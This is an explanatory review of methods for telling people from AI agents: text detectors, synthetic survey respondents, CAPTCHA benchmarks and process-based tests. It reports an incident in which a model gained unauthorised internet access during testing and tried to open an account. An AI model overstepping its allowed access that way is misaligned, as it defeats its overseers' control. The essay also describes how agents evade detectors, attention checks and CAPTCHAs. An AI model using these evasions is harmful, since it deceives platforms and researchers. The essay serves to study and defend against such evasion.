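*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-text detectors into statistical methods, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and general-purpose language models that are asked who wrote a text.

The statistical methods use the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "I stopped at the shop to buy some", a model might give "milk" a probability of 10% and "gravel" one of 0.01%. Because models mostly choose probable words when they write, their text tends to have a higher average log-probability than a person's. For a text of *n* words this is

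(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability of each word given the words before it. The average alone is a crude measure, since a person who writes in clichés also chooses probable words.

DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself:

score = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x*′),

where *x* is the original text and each *x*′ is a copy with small changes that keep the meaning. A model's own wording tends to be close to the most probable way of putting things, so nearly every change lowers the probability and the score is high. Changes to a person's wording can raise the probability as well as lower it, so the score is usually lower.

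A trained classifier needs no such theory. Its developer collects texts of known origin and adjusts a program, often a small language model, until it labels them correctly. The classifier can detect differences that no one thought to look for, but it may fail on text from a model or a community missing from its training data.

### Software and the same conversations

Hager and colleagues tested whether software could pick out the human witness in 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector they class as statistical, was right in 89% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and GPT-5.5 in about 76%, compared with 55% for the original human judges. DetectGPT did no better than guessing, perhaps because it calculated its probabilities with a small, old model that had little in common with the AI witnesses.

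The persona affected the judges very differently.

| Judge | Accuracy against programs without persona | Accuracy against programs with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| People | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The persona altered the tone and apparent personality, which people and language models both seem to rely on, but apparently not the statistical patterns in word choice.

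GPTZero had a different weakness. It was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. ELIZA's clumsy replies are obviously mechanical, but they don't resemble a language model's output. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. Two detectors with such different weaknesses might do better together, but they did not test this.

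These figures make a verifier's task look easier than it is. GPTZero's accuracy on pairs is equivalent to an AUC of 0.89. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that rejects 2% of people would catch only about 39% of machines at that AUC. When GPTZero had to label each transcript separately, as a website would, its accuracy dropped to 77%.

The witnesses were models from 2024 and early 2025. The best judges came out later, so their training data may have included text by those models. The comparison doesn't show how well a detector would do against a newly released model.

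### Rewording and style

Someone who wants to get past a statistical detector can have a second model reword the text. The new wording no longer follows the first model's most probable choices, so the scores that depend on them move toward the human range. Sadasivan and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated rewording greatly weakened several kinds of detector, often with only a slight loss of text quality.

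In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) measured how style instructions affect social media replies. Nine freely downloadable models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. The researchers then trained a classifier on an equal mix of human and machine replies and tested it on replies held out of training. An accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, would mean successful imitation.

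When the models had only a description of the user's personality and interests, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. The description made little difference compared with a bare request for a reply, and for some models it made detection slightly easier. Giving the models ten examples of the user's own replies lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Adding relevant earlier posts by the user lowered it by another 2 to 10 points.

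Further training on human replies, known as fine-tuning, made detection harder for some models that were already trained to follow instructions, but it made several others easier to detect. A model with 70 billion parameters was no more convincing than much smaller ones.

Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 candidate replies and kept the one that a separate program rated most human. This typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, to roughly 70% to 80% overall. The program that chose the replies used simple features such as word length and punctuation, while the classifier was a language model. An adversary can therefore use one detector to prepare text that is harder for another to detect, without access to the second.

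The replies that were hardest to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. That is a problem for researchers who want to simulate particular people, but not for someone who only needs an account to look human. Emotional tone was the most persistent difference, and even the best imitations did not fully match how hostile people's replies were. Similarly, the most successful readers in Bouleimen and colleagues' study often named a lack of sarcasm and humour as a clue.

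A classifier that is 75% accurate is of little use for judging a single reply. If its errors fall equally on both sides, it mistakes a quarter of people for machines, and detectors are even less accurate for some groups, such as people writing in a second language. Pagan and colleagues' classifier also had the advantage of learning from output of the model it was tested on, while a platform rarely knows which model it is facing. But a platform may have hundreds of posts from one account to judge. The models in this experiment were far smaller than the best current ones, which may be better or worse at imitation.

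### Surveys and synthetic respondents

Researchers who run online surveys have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree" on a particular line, to find people who click without reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks target human carelessness, but a language model reads every instruction.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested a "synthetic respondent", a program that gave OpenAI's model o4-mini an invented age, income, education and political party for each survey. The model also received its previous answers to keep its responses consistent. In 6,000 attempts at 20 attention checks, it made ten mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question had instructions for people to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits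 of pi. The model typed 17 every time.

Westwood also tried to detect machines with "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but too hard for most people, such as writing a program in an old computer language. The synthetic respondent declined 97.7% of them. It hid its general knowledge less well, correctly naming 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for ordinary respondents. Even so, its score varied with the persona, from 30% for someone who had not finished high school to 95.5% for someone with a postgraduate degree.

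A survey paying $1.50 cost about $0.05 to complete. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, although the polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. A few false acceptances can therefore matter a great deal when opinion is evenly divided.

The experiment has important gaps. Westwood built software that imitates typing and mouse movements, but generated most of the answers directly from the model to save time, and had no comparison group of people. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that passing a questionnaire is much easier than going undetected on a survey platform, which checks devices and follows each account over many studies. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise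 it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. The objection is still fair, because Westwood tested the questions and not the platform's other defences.

### Countermeasures and their errors

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, supplied the missing comparison. They gave the same survey, with 12 detection tests, to 211 people in person, to several kinds of agent and to respondents from seven online platforms. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others were useless because more than 16% of people failed them. Five worked well:

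- a check for unnatural typing or pasting
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
- two hidden instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person does not see
- Google's reCAPTCHA v3 score

| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
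| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents acting alone | 100% |
| Agents built by experts who did not know the tests | 100% |
| Agent built by an expert who knew the tests | 0% (four tests) |

The last two rows show how much secrecy matters. Six agents from outside experts failed without exception when their designers knew nothing about the tests. The designer who had full knowledge could test an agent against the survey and improve it repeatedly, and the final version always passed. (It made no attempt to get around reCAPTCHA, so its result covers only the other four tests.)

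That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money with it, but someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to. At $6.23 each, the 10 to 52 responses in Westwood's calculation would cost between $62 and $324, plus the cost of obtaining accounts that the platform will invite to the poll.

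Used by itself, the typing check caught every agent that acted alone except the one built to pass it, and it flagged none of the 211 people. Adding the other four tests caught no more of these agents but raised the share of people flagged to 2.4%. The added tests also flagged more respondents on the platforms, though it is hard to know how many of those were agents.

If the five tests catch every agent and also flag 2.4% of people, Prolific's failure rate of 6.0% would mean that about 3.7% of its respondents are agents and that nearly four in ten of those flagged are people. Under the same assumptions, only about 4% of those flagged on Mechanical Turk are people. Prolific's failure rate, however, was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person.

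A study funded by Prolific found fewer suspicious responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector made no errors on 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. The detector then flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the detector.

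A perfect score on 124 people is also limited evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. When agents are rare, a verifier may need a detector that wrongly flags only 1 in 2,000 people. To demonstrate that rate, researchers would have to test about 6,000 verified people without an error.

### A machine's words and a person's presence

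Even a perfect text detector would only establish whether a person or an AI wrote the text, not which one submitted it. A person may submit text copied from a chatbot, and an agent can submit sentences that a person wrote earlier.

Copying appears to be common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as moving their own notes, but Westwood cites another Prolific sample in which 34% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open questions. These respondents were people taking a paid survey, so a platform would be wrong to conclude that they were bots, even though a detector could be right to label their answers "AI".

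Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood blurs this difference. They distinguish a person who gets help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that runs a panel account with no human involvement. These cases need different remedies. A researcher can ask participants not to use chatbots or make copying harder, while a platform has to deal with automated accounts when they register and as they build a history.

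Zhang and colleagues' tests don't separate these cases cleanly. When a person helped the commercial agent Atlas through the survey, a third of the responses passed all five tests. The typing check can also flag a person who pastes a chatbot's answer, so a failure may mean that an agent took the survey or that a participant cheated. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may also miss people who only use AI to improve their own answers.

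Poor answers don't prove that a respondent is a machine either. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman investigated suspected survey bots and found that many were people abroad who knew little English and wanted the payment. In Prolific's study, the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor understanding, but the chatbots the researchers ran for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Removing the worst answers from a survey would therefore exclude some real people and leave in the most capable agents.

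## Puzzles that people solve and machines fail

A CAPTCHA lets the verifier choose a task that programs are bad at, whereas a text detector has to work with whatever the visitor writes. The test becomes less reliable as programs get better at the task.

### The assumption behind the CAPTCHA

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) formally defines this kind of test using three numbers. At least a share α of people must be able to pass with a probability above β. Anyone who has a program that passes with a probability above η must be able to use it to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that it is difficult to solve.

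The second condition uses a method from cryptography. Suppose a website shows a picture from a known collection next to a distorted picture, and asks whether the distorted one is a copy of the first. A program that answers reliably can also find the original of any distorted picture, by running the same comparison on every picture in the collection. So nobody can write a program that reliably passes the test unless they can write one that finds the originals.

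Von Ahn and colleagues prove that step, but they can only assume that the underlying problem is hard. They point out that nobody can prove that every program will fail a test that people pass, because the human brain is itself a program that passes. They also concede that many AI researchers expect AI to solve all such problems eventually. Cryptographers make assumptions too, such as that nobody can factor very large numbers, but they can respond to faster computers by using longer numbers, and CAPTCHA designers have no equivalent adjustment. But a CAPTCHA only has to work for the short time a visitor takes to answer, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

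Under the definition, the attacker may also know everything about the test except the random choices used to generate each puzzle, so a test that depends on a secret design doesn't qualify.

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful even when a program beats it, because whoever wrote the program has solved a useful AI problem. Their example was the distorted word that Yahoo showed to people opening an email account. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already written a program that passed this test about 80% of the time, which von Ahn and colleagues considered real progress in reading text. This is a good argument for studying CAPTCHAs, but it does little to help an email provider whose test has been beaten. It also applies less well today, because general-purpose models can solve many puzzles that nobody built them to solve.

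### From distorted words to logic puzzles

Once neural networks could read distorted words, websites switched to asking visitors to pick the photographs in a grid that showed a given object. In 2014 Google added a checkbox for visitors to confirm that they are not robots. A program can easily tick a box, so that test depends on background signals. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) described an attack on Google's image puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts that attack among the results that ended image recognition as a dependable barrier.

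General-purpose models soon made progress on the same puzzles without special training. In *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 55% of 150 examples collected from Google's service, compared with 86% for people.

Designers had meanwhile moved on to small logic games. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) gathered 20 types of interactive puzzle, including sliders, counting tasks and clicking in a set order. People solved 93% of the puzzles and the best agent 40%, according to figures cited by Kharlamova and colleagues. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that leading models solved 80% to 90% of bingo grids, one of the harder types, in which the visitor swaps two cells to complete a line. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026) tested eight models on ten common types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, with a perfect score on distorted text and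 its lowest score, 56%, on clicking icons in order. Models did worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the test also checked how they had reached the answer.

### TuringSpace

The most informative recent puzzle test is Ding, Zhai and colleagues' *TuringSpace* (November 2026). It has 125 interactive tasks, 25 for each of five spatial abilities. A model works from screenshots and answers by clicking and dragging, with no time limit but a maximum of 50 steps. Every clue appears in a still image, so a model cannot fail because it missed something between screenshots, unless it skipped a frame itself.

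The table shows the share of puzzles solved by people, by GPT-6 Astra (the best of the 16 models) and by Kimi K3 (the best one whose weights anyone can download).

| Ability | Example | People | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding spatial relations | Tap every pumpkin that is mostly hidden behind something | 97.3% | 72.0% | 37.3% |
| Transforming objects in the mind | Mark where the holes are in a sheet that was folded and punched | 92.0% | 85.3% | 33.3% |
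| Adjusting objects by eye | Straighten a crooked photo | 93.3% | 85.3% | 21.3% |
| Planning several moves ahead | Push two crates onto marks without blocking the way | 93.3% | 76.0% | 36.0% |
| Following changes over time | Step through frames to find two people who make eye contact | 94.7% | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| All tasks | | 94.1% | 74.1% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% of the puzzles and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. Small models built specifically to operate computers solved almost none, even one trained on ordinary CAPTCHAs.

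Ding and colleagues examined 380 failures by the three strongest models. In 57% of them, the model had misread the picture, most often by misjudging depth. One model straightened a crooked photo, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off. Poor control was rarely the cause, and none of the 380 failures involved a misplaced click.

The 20-point gap between people and GPT-6 Astra is probably an overestimate, because the models ran at a medium setting for how much they reason before acting. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest. However, these runs used only one version of each task.

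The people who attempted the TuringSpace tasks were three of the paper's authors. They had not built or reviewed the tasks, but they are unlikely to be typical visitors. When Liu and colleagues tested their own puzzles, people with a computing background scored 98.8%, and eight people without one scored 85.2%. The lowest score in the second group, 67%, came from a participant in their eighties. If ordinary visitors trailed the three authors on TuringSpace by the same margin, they would solve about 80%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting.

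### More puzzles and more tries

A website that refused everyone who failed one TuringSpace puzzle would turn away 25.9% of agents running GPT-6 Astra and 5.9% of people. If 500 of 10,000 sign-ups were such agents, it would turn away about 130 agents and 560 people.

Von Ahn and colleagues proposed handling small gaps like this by giving each visitor several puzzles. A program that passes one puzzle 10% of the time passes two in a row only 1% of the time. But people make mistakes too, so they would also fail more often.

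Ding and colleagues made three versions of each task, with different objects and layouts. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions for 58.4% of tasks, compared with 84.8% for people. Each person played only one version, so the human figure is the share of tasks where three different people all succeeded. Requiring users to solve all three versions would therefore catch more agents but turn away about 15% of people.

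The verifier would do better to draw three different tasks than to repeat one. A model that solves one version of a task is likely to solve the next, so repeating the task adds little information. With three tasks drawn at random, GPT-6 Astra's chance of solving all of them is 0.741³, or about 41%, while people's chance hardly changes.

Allowing some mistakes protects people, but it requires many more puzzles. To catch 90% of these agents and turn away no more than 2% of people, a website would need to set 34 puzzles and accept up to five errors. People took 33 seconds per puzzle on average, so the test would last about 19 minutes. This calculation assumes that everyone is equally good at the puzzles, and someone who usually solves 80% of them would probably fail.

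Real websites tend to do the opposite and let visitors try again. If a second try uses a new task, GPT-6 Astra's chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.741)² = 0.933.

If the second try is another version of the same task, the chance is lower, between about 82% and 88%, because the model often fails the same task repeatedly. The table assumes tasks are drawn at random, except in the second row.

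| Rule for passing | People who pass | GPT-6 Astra agents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Solve one puzzle | 94.1% | 74.1% |
| Solve three versions of one task | 84.8% | 58.4% |
| Solve three different tasks | 83% | 41% |
| Solve at least 29 of 34 tasks | 99% | 9% |
| Solve either of two tasks | 99.7% | 93% |

Allowing a second try nearly eliminates the problem of wrongly rejecting people, but then the puzzle stops only about one agent in fifteen. Limiting tries helps only if the website can recognise a returning visitor, and an agent's operator can start again from a new connection.

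### Fresh puzzles as training data

A CAPTCHA needs a new puzzle for every visitor, since otherwise an attacker could store the answers. The program that makes the puzzles must therefore produce an unlimited supply with known solutions, which can also serve as training data.

Ding and colleagues used their own generator this way, producing 500 new versions of most tasks and 200 of the ones with several frames. For each version, a script carried out the known solution and recorded a screenshot after every action. This gave 55,000 worked examples in which each screenshot was paired with the correct next click or drag, without human labeling. After training on them, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, solved 33.1% of the test puzzles, up from 1.6% and slightly more than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

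The test puzzles were new versions of the same 125 tasks, so the result shows how quickly a puzzle becomes less effective once someone has its generator. Progress was also uneven, with the trained model reaching 53.3% on spatial relations but only 16.0% on adjusting objects by eye.

Some of what it learned carried over to other puzzles. Its success rate rose from 56.4% to 73.6% on seven types of conventional CAPTCHA that were not in its training data. It also improved at answering questions about videos of real rooms, which supports von Ahn and colleagues' claim that work on CAPTCHAs can advance AI more generally.

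Commercial puzzle makers can slow attackers down by keeping their generators private, but anyone can collect puzzles from a live website or write a program that produces similar ones. Changing the puzzle therefore helps the verifier only until someone builds a new training set. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 puzzles of 20 familiar types and trained another 9-billion-parameter model on them. The trained model solved 71.7% on the first try.

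### Puzzles that screenshots miss

Two other sets of puzzles appear to show much larger gaps between people and machines than TuringSpace does. In Spatial CAPTCHA, the visitor answers multiple-choice questions about still pictures, such as which cube a flat pattern folds into. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 31.0% right, compared with 21.4% for guessing.

Kharlamova and colleagues report 89.5% for people in one part of their paper and 99.8% in another. The lower figure is the share of questions that at least two people answered correctly, not how often one person succeeds. The format also helps machines, since a program that guesses at random gets at least one of three questions right about half the time. All the models tested date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra now solves 85.3% of the TuringSpace tasks that involve imagined folding, rotating and cutting, where it has to mark or build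 the answer instead of choosing from a list. The puzzles are different, but it would be unwise to rely on the earlier gap between people and machines.

Liu and colleagues' Next-Gen CAPTCHAs have 27 types of puzzle, and the best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, solved only 5.9% of the puzzles. The score is low partly because they kept a type only if a fast model, Gemini 3 Flash, failed it more than 70% of the time in a trial and people nearly always passed. The other models might have done better on some of the discarded types.

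Another part of the gap comes from what the agents could see. Ten of the 27 puzzle types use animation, and in some of these a shape is visible only because its dots move differently from the background, so any single frame looks like random noise. An agent that looks at one screenshot after each action has little chance of solving them. GPT-5.2 solved none of the 50 animated puzzles it tried, but it solved 8 of the 80 that used still pictures and had no time limit. Animation therefore explains the complete failures but not the low scores on the other puzzles.

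The failures on animated puzzles may reflect limits in the agents' software more than in the models. A program that recorded the screen as video and compared successive frames might well find the moving shape, though Liu and colleagues did not test one. Animation also burdens visitors, because some of these puzzles download more than 9 megabytes of images.

Another type depends on timing, because the visitor must click red dots as they appear. Gemini 3 Flash solved 15% of these puzzles. When Liu and colleagues gave it a hint, written by another model that had read the puzzle's code, it solved all of them, so speed was evidently not the obstacle. Hints raised its overall score only from 3.2% to 6.4%, so most of the other types resisted this attack, but a hint is much weaker help than training on thousands of examples.

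### A stuck model and a solved game

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had gained unauthorised access to the internet during testing. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the model tried to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and a CAPTCHA stumped it. An account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) adds that the puzzle asked for the shape that did not match the others. The model went over the same images repeatedly and took so long that the puzzle expired.

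Schneier, a security expert, contrasted this with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, and wrote that it was hard to know what to believe. Both stories could be true, because a model that solves three-quarters of puzzles will sometimes get stuck on an easy one, and a player who can repeat a level will eventually finish a game. Neither story includes a success rate, so controlled tests are better evidence.

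As the Mythos 5 incident shows, a deployed puzzle has an advantage over a benchmark because it can expire. TuringSpace set no time limit, and Liu and colleagues found that models at high reasoning settings could take 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. A two-minute limit would stop such models while allowing most people to finish. It would do little to stop GPT-6 Astra, which used about 319 reasoning tokens per TuringSpace puzzle, compared with 24,015 for Kimi K3.

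Companies that sell puzzles, such as Arkose Labs, have an interest in saying that their products still work. A company can count the visitors who fail, but it cannot tell how many agents pass, because its records list them as people. Researchers who design puzzles have a similar but weaker interest in saying that theirs work. Liu and colleagues present their puzzle design as a practical defence for real websites, and Kharlamova and colleagues write of large-scale commercial use. The most convincing evidence would come from outsiders who ran current agents against a live puzzle and published how many got through.

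### What a puzzle can still do

Liu and colleagues argue that machines must fail almost every time, because a single success lets an agent in. That is true for a website that protects sensitive data. An email provider that wants to prevent bulk sign-ups has an easier task, since it only needs to make each account cost more than it is worth to the attacker. The average price of getting past a puzzle is

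cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

GPT-5.2 attempted 135 Next-Gen puzzles for $3,122, or about $23 each. It solved eight, so each success cost about $390, which is more than almost any account is worth. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks would be financially ruinous at any budget, but an attacker can choose a cheaper model. Gemini 3 Flash solved a smaller share, 3.2%, for a total of $6.50. If that total covers all 519 puzzles it attempted, each success cost about 40 cents.

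Better models reduce the price further. An attacker would need about 1,350 attempts to get 1,000 accounts at GPT-6 Astra's success rate on TuringSpace. The trained 9-billion-parameter model would need about 3,000, but each attempt may well be cheaper because the model is so small. An attacker can also pay people to solve the puzzles, so the price cannot rise above what those people charge, even for a puzzle that no machine can solve.

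The puzzles also take up human visitors' time. If all 9,500 people in the sign-up example had to solve one TuringSpace puzzle each, they would spend about 87 hours in total to impose a small charge on 500 agents. A website can reduce this burden by showing the puzzle only to visitors who already look suspicious.

A puzzle can also stop some agents that are able to solve it, because they refuse to try. Ding and colleagues had to tell the models that the user had authorised them to solve CAPTCHAs, and they prepared a further reassurance for models that stopped to ask. Gemini 4 Argon still repeatedly refused on five attempts. An assistant that a person sends to buy a ticket may similarly hand the puzzle back to that person. An attacker can write the same authorisation or use a model that doesn't refuse, and will then mainly care about the price of solving the puzzle.

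## How a task is carried out

A model may solve a puzzle in a way that few people would. A website that records every click can look for such differences, so it no longer needs a puzzle that machines fail. A task's output is its result, such as a correct answer or a score. A process feature is a measure of how the visitor carried out the task, such as the order of the clicks or the response to a loss.

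### One grid, two ways of solving it

Suppose a CAPTCHA shows nine photographs in three rows, numbered 1 to 9, with traffic lights in 2, 3, 5 and 8. Two visitors choose these four, so their answers are identical. But one clicks them in reading order (2, 3, 5, 8), while the other jumps around the grid (5, 2, 8, 3).

Two visitors with the same score can make different mistakes. Suppose each gets eight grids out of ten right. On the other two, the first visitor also clicks a photograph that shows only the pole of a traffic light, while the second misses a traffic light. The first visitor has overselected, which means choosing photographs that don't contain the object.

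According to Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did about as well as people on a grid of this kind, but differed from them in click order, changes of direction and overselection. These differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they may still be too small to classify one visitor, especially from the few clicks on a single grid.

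### The Process Turing Test

The grid is one of 30 tasks in a study that Rmus and colleagues published in May 2026. They propose a "Process Turing Test", which checks whether a machine does a task the way people do, because its answers alone may no longer distinguish it from a person.

The idea comes from cognitive science. People have limited attention and memory and often little time, so they rely on shortcuts that produce typical errors. A language model has different limits and may reach the same answer without those shortcuts. Agrawal, who co-wrote the study, explains this in *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature* using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and how it physically carries out that procedure. Turing's game tests only the answers, and Agrawal wants to test the other levels as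 well.

However, a website receives a visitor's clicks and their timing, not the mental procedure behind them. These are also behaviour, only in finer detail, so the limits set by total variation distance apply to process features too. A program could produce a human-looking record by a quite different procedure. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* concedes that someone could easily write a bot with human biases on one particular task, but argues that nobody knows how to imitate all of human psychology at once. Agrawal adds that, as with puzzles, a test only has to make forging human behaviour cost more than the forger gains.

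*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses the idea for a different purpose, assessing how people and machines think. It proposes scoring both on the same process features, so a solver with a worse answer could get the higher score. It cites Rmus and colleagues' result as evidence that such features can be measured from behaviour. Those measurements are enough for a verifier, which has to detect that two sources differ but doesn't have to work out what the difference implies about their minds.

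### Thirty tasks

The battery combines the CAPTCHA with 29 classic psychological tasks. Participants look for a red circle among red squares and blue circles, tap along to a rhythm, or choose between a small payment now and a larger one later. Rmus and colleagues compared 97 people with 150 runs by three agents, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agents matched people's scores on 13 tasks. The table shows how well classifiers separated people from agents on average.

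| Tasks | AUC from process features | AUC from scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with matched scores | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| The other 17 tasks | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Process features worked about equally well in both groups. Roundtable also reports that, across the battery, the gap in scores did not correlate with how easily process features separated people from agents.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.55 is partly a result of how the tasks were grouped. Scores are naturally poor evidence of who is human on tasks selected because people and agents score alike. Over all 30 tasks, the averages are 0.87 for process and 0.69 for scores, which is still a large advantage for process.

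The process measures also overlap with output. Several of them are accuracies on part of a task, such as the share of correct answers on the harder items, so they give a classifier a more detailed version of the score as well as information about how the participant behaved. This overlap doesn't matter to a verifier, who can use either kind of evidence, but it weakens the claim that process rather than output separates people from machines.

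The classifiers learned from sessions labelled as human or agent. For three of the decision-making tasks, Rmus and colleagues combined the features in a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the session separately. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and applies a series of simple checks, such as whether the participant changed decks after more than half of all losses. The share of trees that classify a session as human can serve as its score.

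The forest had an AUC of 0.89 ± 0.03 on sessions left out of its training data. It labelled 7.6% of GPT-5's sessions as human, and none of Gemini's or Claude's, when the threshold for that label was a score of at least 0.5.

### Digit span and the limits of memory

In the digit span task, the participant sees a series of digits and then repeats it. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites human averages of seven digits forward and five backward. It also reports that six open models from 2024 repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly.

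An agent that repeats 50 digits can be identified by its score, but it could easily stop at seven. Rmus and colleagues therefore also measure how accuracy falls as lists get longer, how often participants swap digits or insert wrong ones, and whether they remember the start and end of a list better than the middle. An agent imitating a person has to match these patterns too.

A model can usually still read the digits while it answers, so the task doesn't really compare its memory with a person's. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models and left the digits visible. The models were right on 75% of nine-digit lists, compared with 33% for people. When the task was to reverse a list of only three digits, the models were right 61% of the time and people 96%. A verifier could use either difference, but the second is less likely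 to last, since a better model could easily learn to reverse three digits.

### Stroop and interference

In the Stroop task, the participant names the colour a word appears in and ignores the word's meaning. When the word "BLUE" appears in green, people tend to answer more slowly, because reading is automatic and they have to suppress the word. According to Roundtable's essay, agents don't experience this interference and can answer at the same speed every time.

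Hou and colleagues found that when a word named a different colour from its own, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models often answered with the word itself. The test was a text version in which a label stated the colour, but models that look at images make similar mistakes. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports lower accuracy on conflicting items for every model it tested.

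These results show that a verifier would be wrong to treat any interference as a sign of a person. Many models show more interference than people do, and in the nine largest models Hou and colleagues tested, the amount no longer differed reliably from the human amount. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request changed the size of the effect in the same model, so an operator may be able to adjust an agent's interference by rewriting its prompt. Hou and colleagues did not time the answers, so their results don't refute the claim about speed.

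### The Iowa Gambling Task and the response to losses

The participant repeatedly draws cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay more per card but lose money over time, while decks C and D pay less per card but make money over time. Nobody tells the participant this, so they have to learn it from their wins and losses.

The score depends on how often the participant chooses the good decks. The process features describe how the participant got there. The lose-shift rate, for example, is the share of losses after which the participant changes decks. Someone who loses on 20 cards and moves to another deck after 12 of them has a rate of 60%. Another feature, deck entropy, measures how evenly the choices are spread:

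*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of cards drawn from deck *i*. Someone who draws only from D has an entropy of 0, and someone who draws equally from C and D has an entropy of 0.69. Both earn the same in the long run, so the score cannot tell them apart.

Real players do differ in this way. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 120 people and five models on the task, with new wording and payoffs in case the models had memorised the original. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from C and D, but every model drew more from one than the other. All five models scored higher than people and chose more consistently, and all except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to losses.

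GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred D, which has rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C. A rule that identified machines by a preference for D would miss two of the five models.

### Three agents in training, the same three in the test

This variety is a problem for Rmus and colleagues' main result, because they tested their classifiers on new sessions from the same three agents used in training (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The classifiers could have learned what is peculiar to those agents instead of what separates people from machines in general.

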